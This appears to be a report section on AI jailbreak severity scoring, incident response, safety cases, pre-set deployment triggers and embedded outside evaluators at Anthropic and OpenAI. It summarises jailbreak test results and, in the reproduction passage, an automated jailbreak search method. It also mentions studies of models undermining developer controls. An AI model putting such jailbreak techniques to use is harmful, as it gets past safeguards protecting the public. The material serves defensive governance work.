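Both industry scales measure how much a jailbreak adds to what is already available, so a grade of 0 will cover more dangerous help as models improve. The least protected models influence this baseline most. In July, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested how much it would cost to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. If testers count a jailbroken Grok as an available tool, a jailbreak of Fable 5 that unlocks no more than Grok can do scores 0.

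That is a sensible way for one company to decide what to fix first. The Forum also says that a jailbreak with a score of 0 may still be harmful and that developers should handle it under their ordinary policies. But a government needs to know the total danger as well as each model's marginal risk, so testers should also report how much harm the output could do.

### Who does the grading

A developer that grades jailbreaks of its own models has a reason to grade them low. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares this with software companies keeping their own vulnerability scores, as some do, and recommends giving the scale to an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security standards. The author helped found OWASP's project for scoring AI flaws, so he isn't neutral about who should run the scale, but developers still have the conflict of interest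 he describes.

A company could still get a low grade under the rule that nobody may lower a calculated level. It could score capability gain at 0, which makes the other three scores irrelevant, so that score most needs an outside check. The Forum's framework spreads the assessment over several companies, but all of them sell models or have invested in them. Hayum would give it to CAISI and the NSA instead. They have no product to defend, but after the dispute over Fable 5, a company might not trust them to be impartial either.

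### Adding the scores

Adding the scores is also open to question, because a score of 2 is worse than a score of 1 but not necessarily twice as bad, and a point for discoverability may matter less than a point for capability gain. Suppose one jailbreak scores 4 for capability gain, 1 for breadth and 0 on the other axes, while another scores 2, 1, 1 and 1. Both total 5, so an expert-level attack that only a specialist could find and use would get the same provisional level as a modest one that many people could copy.

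Adding the scores is easier to defend if each point stands for a fixed multiple, because analysts often estimate risk by multiplying an attack's harm by its likelihood. If every point meant a threefold increase, scores of 2 and 1 would combine to 3² × 3¹ = 3³, or 27 times the starting risk, so adding the scores would amount to multiplying the factors they represent. This fits Anthropic's description of the levels as exponential. It also explains why a capability gain of zero needs its own rule. A score of 0 leaves the product unchanged, since 3⁰ = 1, but a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new should add no risk. This defence works only if a point stands for the same multiple on every axis, and Anthropic's draft offers no measurements to show that it does.

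0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* uses different weights to score jailbreaks from 0 to 10, for a programme that rewards people who find them. The share of vendors affected makes up 25% of the score, the share of models 15%, and the range of subjects and the danger of the output 30% each. A technique that works on every model tested therefore gets at least four points, however harmless its output. On the CJS scale, by contrast, finding that other models produce the same output can reduce the grade to 0. 0DIN's score is more useful for finding out how many products need repair, while the CJS scale is more useful for estimating what an attacker gains from one of them.

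### What the scales leave out

The CJS scale and the Forum's framework cover only cyber misuse, so they would not help grade a jailbreak that yields advice on a pathogen, an agent that deletes the wrong files or an assistant that gives the wrong dose. Hayum's axes could cover any subject a jailbreak unlocks, but they assume that somebody is trying to misuse the model.

None of the three schemes has an axis for where a customer has installed the model. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more serious in a model that can change a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. According to Kumari, Microsoft similarly says to judge an incident by its consequences, such as whether someone gained unauthorised access. A developer can't know the details of every customer's system, so customers would have to adjust the grade themselves. Resilient Cyber expects most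 won't, because most didn't adjust the grades of software flaws.

The software industry has used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to score flaws from 0 to 10 for almost two decades, but Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. Attackers may never use a severe flaw but use a moderate one every day. A newer system, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, and can reportedly cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and uses a decision procedure that considers more of the circumstances.

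Jailbreak scores could mislead companies in the same way if they fix jailbreaks in order of score. But unlike most software makers, the provider of a hosted model can search its records for signs that customers have already used a technique. A moderate jailbreak that appears in a hundred accounts probably deserves attention before a severe one that appears in none.

### From report to diagnosis

In their 2023 plan, O'Brien and colleagues divided incident response into preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery with follow-up. Hayum's proposal details the steps for responding to a jailbreak, and developers have since adopted some of them.

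The first step is to get the details of a jailbreak from the person who finds it to someone who can act on them. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that developers must give outside researchers effective channels for this. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is one such channel, but it concentrates on universal jailbreaks. The company's newer programme for Fable 5 also accepts narrower cyber jailbreaks, and its plan to monitor the main channels around the clock would keep serious reports from waiting over a weekend.

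The developer or an outside tester then has to reproduce the jailbreak, repeating the reported prompt to see how reliably it works and varying it to see how far the weakness extends. Testers can automate much of this. Hayum describes Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a method UK AISI developed in February 2026. It starts with harmful prompts that the model always refuses, then adds random distortions until some get through. The attacker uses the share that gets through as a score to tell whether a change to the attack text has helped, without any other feedback from the model. The attacker gradually removes the distortions while improving the text, until the undistorted prompts work. A search like this would probably soon get past a patch that blocks only the reported wording.

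The next step is to test other models, which determines the capability gain and shows which other developers need a warning. In June, Anthropic published its comparison 18 days after the government's order. A tester that already had access to the main models and a stock of difficult, unpublished tasks could run such a comparison much faster.

A failure should be graded at least twice. A provisional grade, given within hours, can be based on the report and a few reproductions, and a fuller one can follow when the comparison is done. Each grade should be recorded with its date, the tools used for comparison and who chose the scores, so that a critic can dispute a particular judgement instead of the whole result.

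### Choosing a remedy

Hayum's remedies escalate from patching the jailbreak to changing the safeguards more broadly, checking users' identity, and cutting off public access. Anthropic has made a firm promise only about the worst cases, such as a jailbreak that somebody is using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. In its June announcement, it said it will begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it has confirmed that a jailbreak is that severe. It has not said what it will do at each lower level.

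A grade isn't enough to choose a remedy, because remedies differ in how burdensome they are and how much harm they prevent. Suppose two jailbreaks are both graded CJS-3, but one works only through a file-upload feature that few customers use, while the other exploits the model's basic ability to write code. Turning off uploads would deal with the first and affect few customers. The second might take months to patch, and the developer might have to limit coding to vetted users until then.

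The remedy also depends on how certain the grade is. For Amazon's finding, a confirmed CJS-0 would have justified a patch at the normal pace. A provisional grade that might turn out to be CJS-3 would have justified sending code repairs to an older model for a few days while testers finished the comparison.

Some of the best remedies don't involve the model. If a jailbreak has revealed flaws in a particular program, warning the program's maker may protect more people than changing a classifier. Hayum similarly suggests that the government help likely targets strengthen their defences. Anthropic has promised to take part in the federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the executive order of 2 June established.

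### Disclosure and restoration

Researchers who find a flaw in software usually tell its maker first and publish the details after a repair is available. This practice works well for hosted models because customers do not have to install the repair. But a jailbreak's wording may also work on competitors' models and on published weights that no repair will reach. Other developers and the government agencies that Anthropic has promised to inform therefore need private notice before the details are published. It may be better never to publish the exact prompt.

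Before restoring a restricted system, testers should try the original technique and its variants on the repaired version, rerun the regression tests, and count how many more ordinary requests the new safeguard blocks. The provider can then readmit customers in stages and watch for new attempts. It should also tell customers what has changed. For example, a company that built a code-repair tool on Fable 5 would want to know that more of its requests now go to Opus 4.8.

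O'Brien and colleagues' follow-up stage could supply the data on exploitation that jailbreak scoring still lacks. EPSS works because its designers can compare thousands of software flaws with records of which ones attackers used. If developers published each jailbreak's score and later reported whether anyone had exploited it, researchers could check whether the high-scoring jailbreaks were the dangerous ones.

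## How can deployment decisions be tied to evidence in advance?

A manager who learns of a serious jailbreak has to choose a remedy while customers, colleagues and perhaps officials argue about it. The choice is easier if the company has already decided what evidence a system needs to stay in use, which result would lead it to restrict the system, and who can order the restriction. Developers' published frameworks answer some of these questions for new releases but few of them for systems already in use.

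### Safety cases

A safety case consists of a claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use, evidence for that claim, and an argument that connects the two. In an invented example, a company wants to keep a public chatbot in use for another three months. The underlying model could help someone make a chemical weapon, so a safety classifier screens requests and answers. The company claims that the chatbot will not give anyone significant help with such a weapon during those three months. It argues that people seeking such help must either ask openly or use a jailbreak, so the main claim holds if three smaller claims do.

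| Smaller claim | Evidence | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier stops people who ask openly | It blocked all 3,000 openly harmful requests in a random sample | Well: at most about one such request in 1,000 should get through |
| Attackers will rarely find a jailbreak | Red-teamers found none in 500 hours | Weakly: attackers may be more skilled and will have more time |
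| Staff will block any jailbreak within a day | In a drill, they found and blocked a planted one in 20 hours | Partly: there was only one drill, and staff knew it was coming |

The weak step is the claim about attackers, because the chatbot's robustness against them is unverified. By the rule of three, 500 hours without a jailbreak are compatible with a rate as high as one per 167 hours, so twenty attackers who each spend ten hours a week might find about one a week. Quick repairs would not fully solve this, since 20 hours is long enough for someone to copy instructions the company cannot take back. The company should gather more evidence, or turn off detailed chemistry answers and make its case for the narrower service.

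The argument also omits the danger that someone could steal the model's weights, since a thief would need neither an open request nor a jailbreak. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, so such gaps are probably common.

In its 2025 guidance on safeguards, UK AISI asks developers to state, before gathering evidence, what their safeguards must achieve, and to plan for reassessment after deployment. In an example safety case from the same year, Joshua Clymer and colleagues, including UK AISI researchers, describe a hypothetical developer that measures how much effort red-teamers need to get past its safeguards, then estimates how many attackers that effort would deter. The developer repeats the exercise during deployment, so it can see if the safety case weakens as attackers improve. But the estimate depends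 on assumptions about attackers that are hard to check.

Another weak step in a safety case that relies on layered safeguards is assuming that the layers fail independently, because they may not. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which proposes a method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, recommends assuming independence only when there is evidence for it. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of attacks and the model's own training fails to stop 20%. Without evidence of independence, the share that gets past both could be anything from zero to 10%, so a cautious safety case would use 10%.

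OpenAI's September 2026 post on safety cases covers training, not release. An argument that a company can safely train a model on its own computers does not show that the model would withstand jailbreak attempts by the public. Customers could use a safety case for the finished model as part of their own. A hospital, for example, could combine it with evidence about its staff and equipment. Developers do not currently provide such cases, according to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026).

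### The risk of a one-sided argument

People who write a safety case usually want to conclude that the system is safe, and may stop looking for problems once they have a plausible argument. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year flying record was safe anyway.

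Barrett and colleagues also worry that companies increasingly produce safety cases without really understanding them. Companies are under pressure to work faster, and AI tools can write a coherent document that nobody at the company fully understands. They propose that the decision-maker write down how well they understand the case, what they don't understand and whether those gaps matter. The decision-maker would also have to show that they can explain the case, reason from it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it and revise it. In the chatbot example, someone might ask the manager which claim would fail if the classifier stopped working for an hour.

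Barrett and colleagues tried their method on two scenarios, one about a fictional robotics company. They found that it changed the planned system and the decision as well as the paperwork. However, they did not try the tests of understanding on real decision-makers. A simpler precaution is to pay somebody to write the opposing case and to give the decision-maker both documents.

### Triggers set beforehand

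A trigger specifies what a company will do if a measurement reaches a certain level. Stock exchanges use triggers to halt trading after a sharp fall in prices. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, point out that exchanges write these rules while everyone is calm. A trigger for the invented chatbot might look like this:

| Part of the trigger | What the company has agreed |
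|---|---|
| Measured quantity | How many of 20 forbidden chemistry questions the chatbot usefully answers when testers use the reported jailbreak |
| Threshold | Five |
| Deadline | 24 hours after staff first reproduce the jailbreak; an unfinished test counts as reaching the threshold |
| Person responsible | The head of security, or a named deputy, without needing anyone's permission |
| Fallback | An older model, which lacks the dangerous knowledge, answers all chemistry questions |
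| Condition for return | The repaired classifier blocks all of 299 new variations of the attack and no more than 4% of harmless chemistry questions |

On Monday at 10 a.m., staff reproduce a jailbreak that an outside researcher has reported. By 10 a.m. on Tuesday, testers have tried 12 of the 20 questions and received four useful answers. Because the test is unfinished, the head of security sends chemistry questions to the older model. The sales director objects that four answers are fewer than five and that an important customer expects a demonstration on Wednesday. Someone records the objection, but chemistry questions continue to go to the older model.

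The testers finish on Wednesday with seven useful answers. On Thursday, engineers test a repair, but one of the 299 attempts gets through, so they start on another. On Friday, the second repair blocks all 299 new attempts and only 3% of the harmless questions. The head of security restores the normal service on Saturday.

Without the trigger, the sales director could have used Tuesday's incomplete result as a reason to wait. Starting the deadline countdown only when staff reproduce a jailbreak also prevents a prankster from shutting down the service with a false report. But staff could then avoid the deadline by investigating slowly, so the company would need to record when each report arrived and set a time limit for the first attempt to reproduce the jailbreak.

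A classifier could also meet the condition for return by luck. One that misses 1% of the variations has about a 5% chance of blocking all 299. If engineers tried ten repairs no better than this, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one passed. The company could limit the number of tries or require more trials after each failure. Even a pass that wasn't due to luck would be weak evidence that the classifier could block a completely different jailbreak.

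### Rewriting the threshold and training for the test

Companies may rewrite a threshold when it becomes inconvenient, much as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. But sometimes they are right to change it, because a rule written in calm conditions can turn out to be bad. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day if a leading share index fell 7%. The markets closed early twice in four days, and the regulator suspended the rule, saying it had encouraged some investors to rush to sell.

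A company can let managers correct mistakes in its deployment rule without making the rule easy to escape when it applies. For example, it could publish its reason for any change, wait 30 days before the change takes effect, and continue to apply the old rule to failures already under investigation.

Once a product's continued sale depends on a test, engineers also have a reason to train the classifier on the test's 20 questions. An outside tester could keep the questions secret and replace them after each use. Engineers could still neglect dangers outside chemistry, because no trigger covers them.

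### When approval should expire

A company that tested its chatbot in January may have changed the model, the classifier and the available tools by June. Srivastava proposes keeping a register that states, for each piece of evidence, exactly which version and settings it came from, when someone must review it and which parts of the system it depends on. When one of those parts changes, the effect on the evidence depends on how large the change is and how much the evidence relies on that part:

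| How much the evidence depends on the changed part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Moderately | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

In a review, a person confirms that the evidence still holds. If a retest is due, the company can't use the evidence for new decisions and can rely on it for the existing approval only until a stated deadline. If the evidence is invalid, the company can't use it for either purpose.

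Suppose the company gives its chatbot a new underlying model, which is a major change. The results from the 500 hours of red-teaming depended critically on the old model, so they become invalid, and the claim that jailbreaks are rare becomes unresolved. The repair drill depended only slightly on the model, so someone only needs to check that it still applies. Adding web browsing could also invalidate the red-teaming results, because it would expose the chatbot to prompt injection.

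The table doesn't cover new attacks because they don't change the system, but each entry in the register also lists events that would invalidate the evidence. For the chatbot, the company could list any jailbreak that reaches the trigger's threshold. A published technique that works on similar models should at least lead to a retest, even if nobody has tried it on the chatbot.

Under this system, every approval has an end date, and it ends sooner if the evidence behind it stops being valid. If that leaves a claim about severe or irreversible harm unresolved, the company must restrict the service, and can keep it running only if a tested control outside the model prevents that harm from reaching people. Limiting the chatbot to 5% of customers would not be enough, because those customers could still get the dangerous answers.

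Srivastava also wants companies to set the highest acceptable failure rate before testing. If a company chose 1% and ran 200 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1.5%, so the test would not establish that the system met the limit. Without a limit set in advance, a manager might see the clean result and decide that 2% was the standard.

The company would decide what counts as a patch. It could avoid a retest by labelling a major change as a smaller one, as some federal agencies avoided safeguards by relabelling their uses of AI. It could also forget to list a dependency. Many small patches could together change a system greatly without any of them requiring a retest. Srivastava acknowledges that the rules do not handle this and suggests a limit on accumulated changes.

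Srivastava does not claim that R-BED improves decisions or outcomes. He demonstrates it on an invented customer-refund agent, describes the entries in the table as illustrative defaults, and lists hypotheses for others to test. How much work it requires is also unknown. A developer that changes its product every week might spend a lot of staff time on reviews, or start approving changes without much thought.

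### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators with enough access can check whether a company has labelled a change honestly. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting such evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Both companies have since begun to do so.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing the redacted material.

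OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares the arrangements at the two companies. METR's work at OpenAI concerns reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well.

| Evaluator | What it does | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Assesses risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
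| SecureBio, at Anthropic | Reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Spends four months studying whether models try to undermine their developers' controls | Can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved |
| METR, at OpenAI | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers a single run, with a broader study of monitoring still under discussion |
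| Transluce, at OpenAI | Spends six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Analyses what happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. She thinks interviews with employees matter because they reveal what outsiders have missed. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that this kind of work has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

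Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo's team cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team establishes it independently. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work. This right is valuable because readers can at least find out which questions OpenAI did not let Apollo answer. METR used a similar right in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four developers, to tell readers that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

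Mowshowitz welcomes the work but points out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI's first assessments also focus on models in training and internal use, so they may reveal little about whether a product already on sale can withstand jailbreaks. Transluce and OpenAI hope to follow up in early 2027 with a study that covers how test results affect release decisions, which would be more useful for tying deployment to evidence.

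### Can evaluators be independent?

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, who depend on the two companies for access. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its June post about GPT-5.6 Sol. Goodfire has a different conflict of interest. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

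Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation cannot be truly independent if OpenAI has the final say over much of what evaluators examine. Mother Jones has a conflict of interest, since its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. But three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired make a similar complaint, according to Mowshowitz. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says that in his last week he saw outside evaluators bargaining over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised. The three may resent the company, but they saw the arrangements from the inside.

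Developers have good reason to limit evaluators' access, because an evaluator with copies of their secrets is another target for thieves. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, though it believes nobody obtained sensitive information. Evaluators can reduce this risk by working on the developer's own computers, and the risk does not justify preventing them from talking to staff.

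Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that all developers pay into a common fund managed by an independent body, so that no company pays its own evaluators. In an experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat, paying auditors centrally and assigning them to factories at random greatly reduced false reports. The same approach could work for AI, but an evaluator would still need the developer's cooperation to learn how the systems work.

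A lack of time can restrict an evaluator as much as a lack of money. According to Mother Jones, the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. The researchers acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers.

### Who can say no

None of the evaluators has an announced power to stop a model. Even METR's team at Anthropic can only investigate, warn and publish. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving an outside supervisor a contractual right to halt a short list of actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability or letting agents operate outside a sandbox. The company's chief executive could not dismiss the supervisor.

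A supervisor with that power might use it too often, because they would take the blame for a disaster but lose nothing if a useful service went offline. A company could limit this by making the stop temporary. For example, the supervisor could pause the chatbot's chemistry answers for 72 hours, after which the board would have to extend the pause or give written reasons for ending it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies for a named person who can stop a system, the date that person received this power, a number that outsiders can check, and a stop that somebody has used or tested. An untested stop may not work when a company needs it. The head of security in the chatbot example could switch to the older model every three months as a drill, which would show whether the fallback worked and how many customers the switch disrupted.

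Rosenbacke and colleagues compare deployment decisions with a rocket launch, where controllers check with each station and a single "no-go" holds the launch. But NASA had such checks when it launched Challenger. The senior officials who approved that launch did not know about an earlier restriction on the booster joints, so they had less reason to say no. Authority also does little good if its holder is reluctant to use it. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers over the bank, but never used the strongest ones before it collapsed in 2023.

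### Writing down the decision

A written record makes it harder to overrule a warning without giving a reason. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to write the record before they act. It would state who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether the company could still stop or undo the action. Somebody would later add what happened. For the chatbot, Tuesday's record might read:

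The head of security has decided to send chemistry questions to the older model from 10 a.m. and can reverse the decision within minutes. Testing has so far produced four useful answers to 12 questions, with eight questions untested. The sales director objects, expecting to lose a customer and considering the result below the threshold. The decision is going ahead because, under the agreed rule, an unfinished test counts as reaching the threshold. The next review will take place when the testers finish.

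If the head of security had left the chatbot unchanged, the company would have had to explain in the record why it was ignoring its own rule. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing a summary that names the person who decided, but keeping objectors' names confidential so that junior employees can speak up safely. They also recommend judging the quality of the decision and not just its result. A surgeon whose employer looks only at death rates can improve them by refusing the sickest patients, and a manager punished for every bad outcome might withdraw useful systems at the slightest doubt.

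Written records can also end up in court. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company that fears such lawsuits may tell employees to raise their doubts by phone. If companies had to record every deployment decision, a missing record would look suspicious, but the records could still leave out employees' doubts. An evaluator who could interview employees privately might discover objections that nobody wrote down.

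### Do these procedures change decisions?

There is little evidence from AI about embedded evaluators, and there appears to be no public case yet in which one caused a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Outsiders with good access can evidently find problems that employees have missed, though. METR lists two three-week exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which outside testers discovered new weaknesses in the companies' systems for monitoring AI agents. Anthropic also revised its 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models several times while METR was reviewing it, so the review affected what the company wrote.

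Clinical trials provide stronger evidence that setting terms in advance can change conclusions. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials funded by America's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main measure. Researchers then began to register their main measure publicly before seeing the results, and only two of the 25 later trials reported such a benefit. Treatments may also have become harder to improve, but the size of the drop suggests that some earlier researchers chose what to emphasise after seeing their data. An AI developer that sets its pass mark after a test can likewise choose one that its system meets.

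Evidence from banking gives some support for close supervision. The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district receive more attention from supervisors, and Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser (2020) used this to compare them with similar banks elsewhere. The more closely supervised banks held safer loans but did not grow more slowly or earn less. However, their supervisors could order changes, which AI evaluators cannot do.

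Surgical checklists show that the same procedure can produce different results. In a study published in 2009, deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals around the world introduced a checklist. When Ontario later required checklists, a study of 101 hospitals found no significant reduction in deaths, although the hospitals reported almost complete compliance. Ontario's death rate was already lower, which left less room for improvement, and some staff may have ticked the boxes without changing how they worked.

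AI developers could check whether their procedures work by counting how many decisions changed after someone objected. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider this count more informative than the number of stops, because frequent stops could mean either that supervisors are alert or that the company keeps letting problems reach them.
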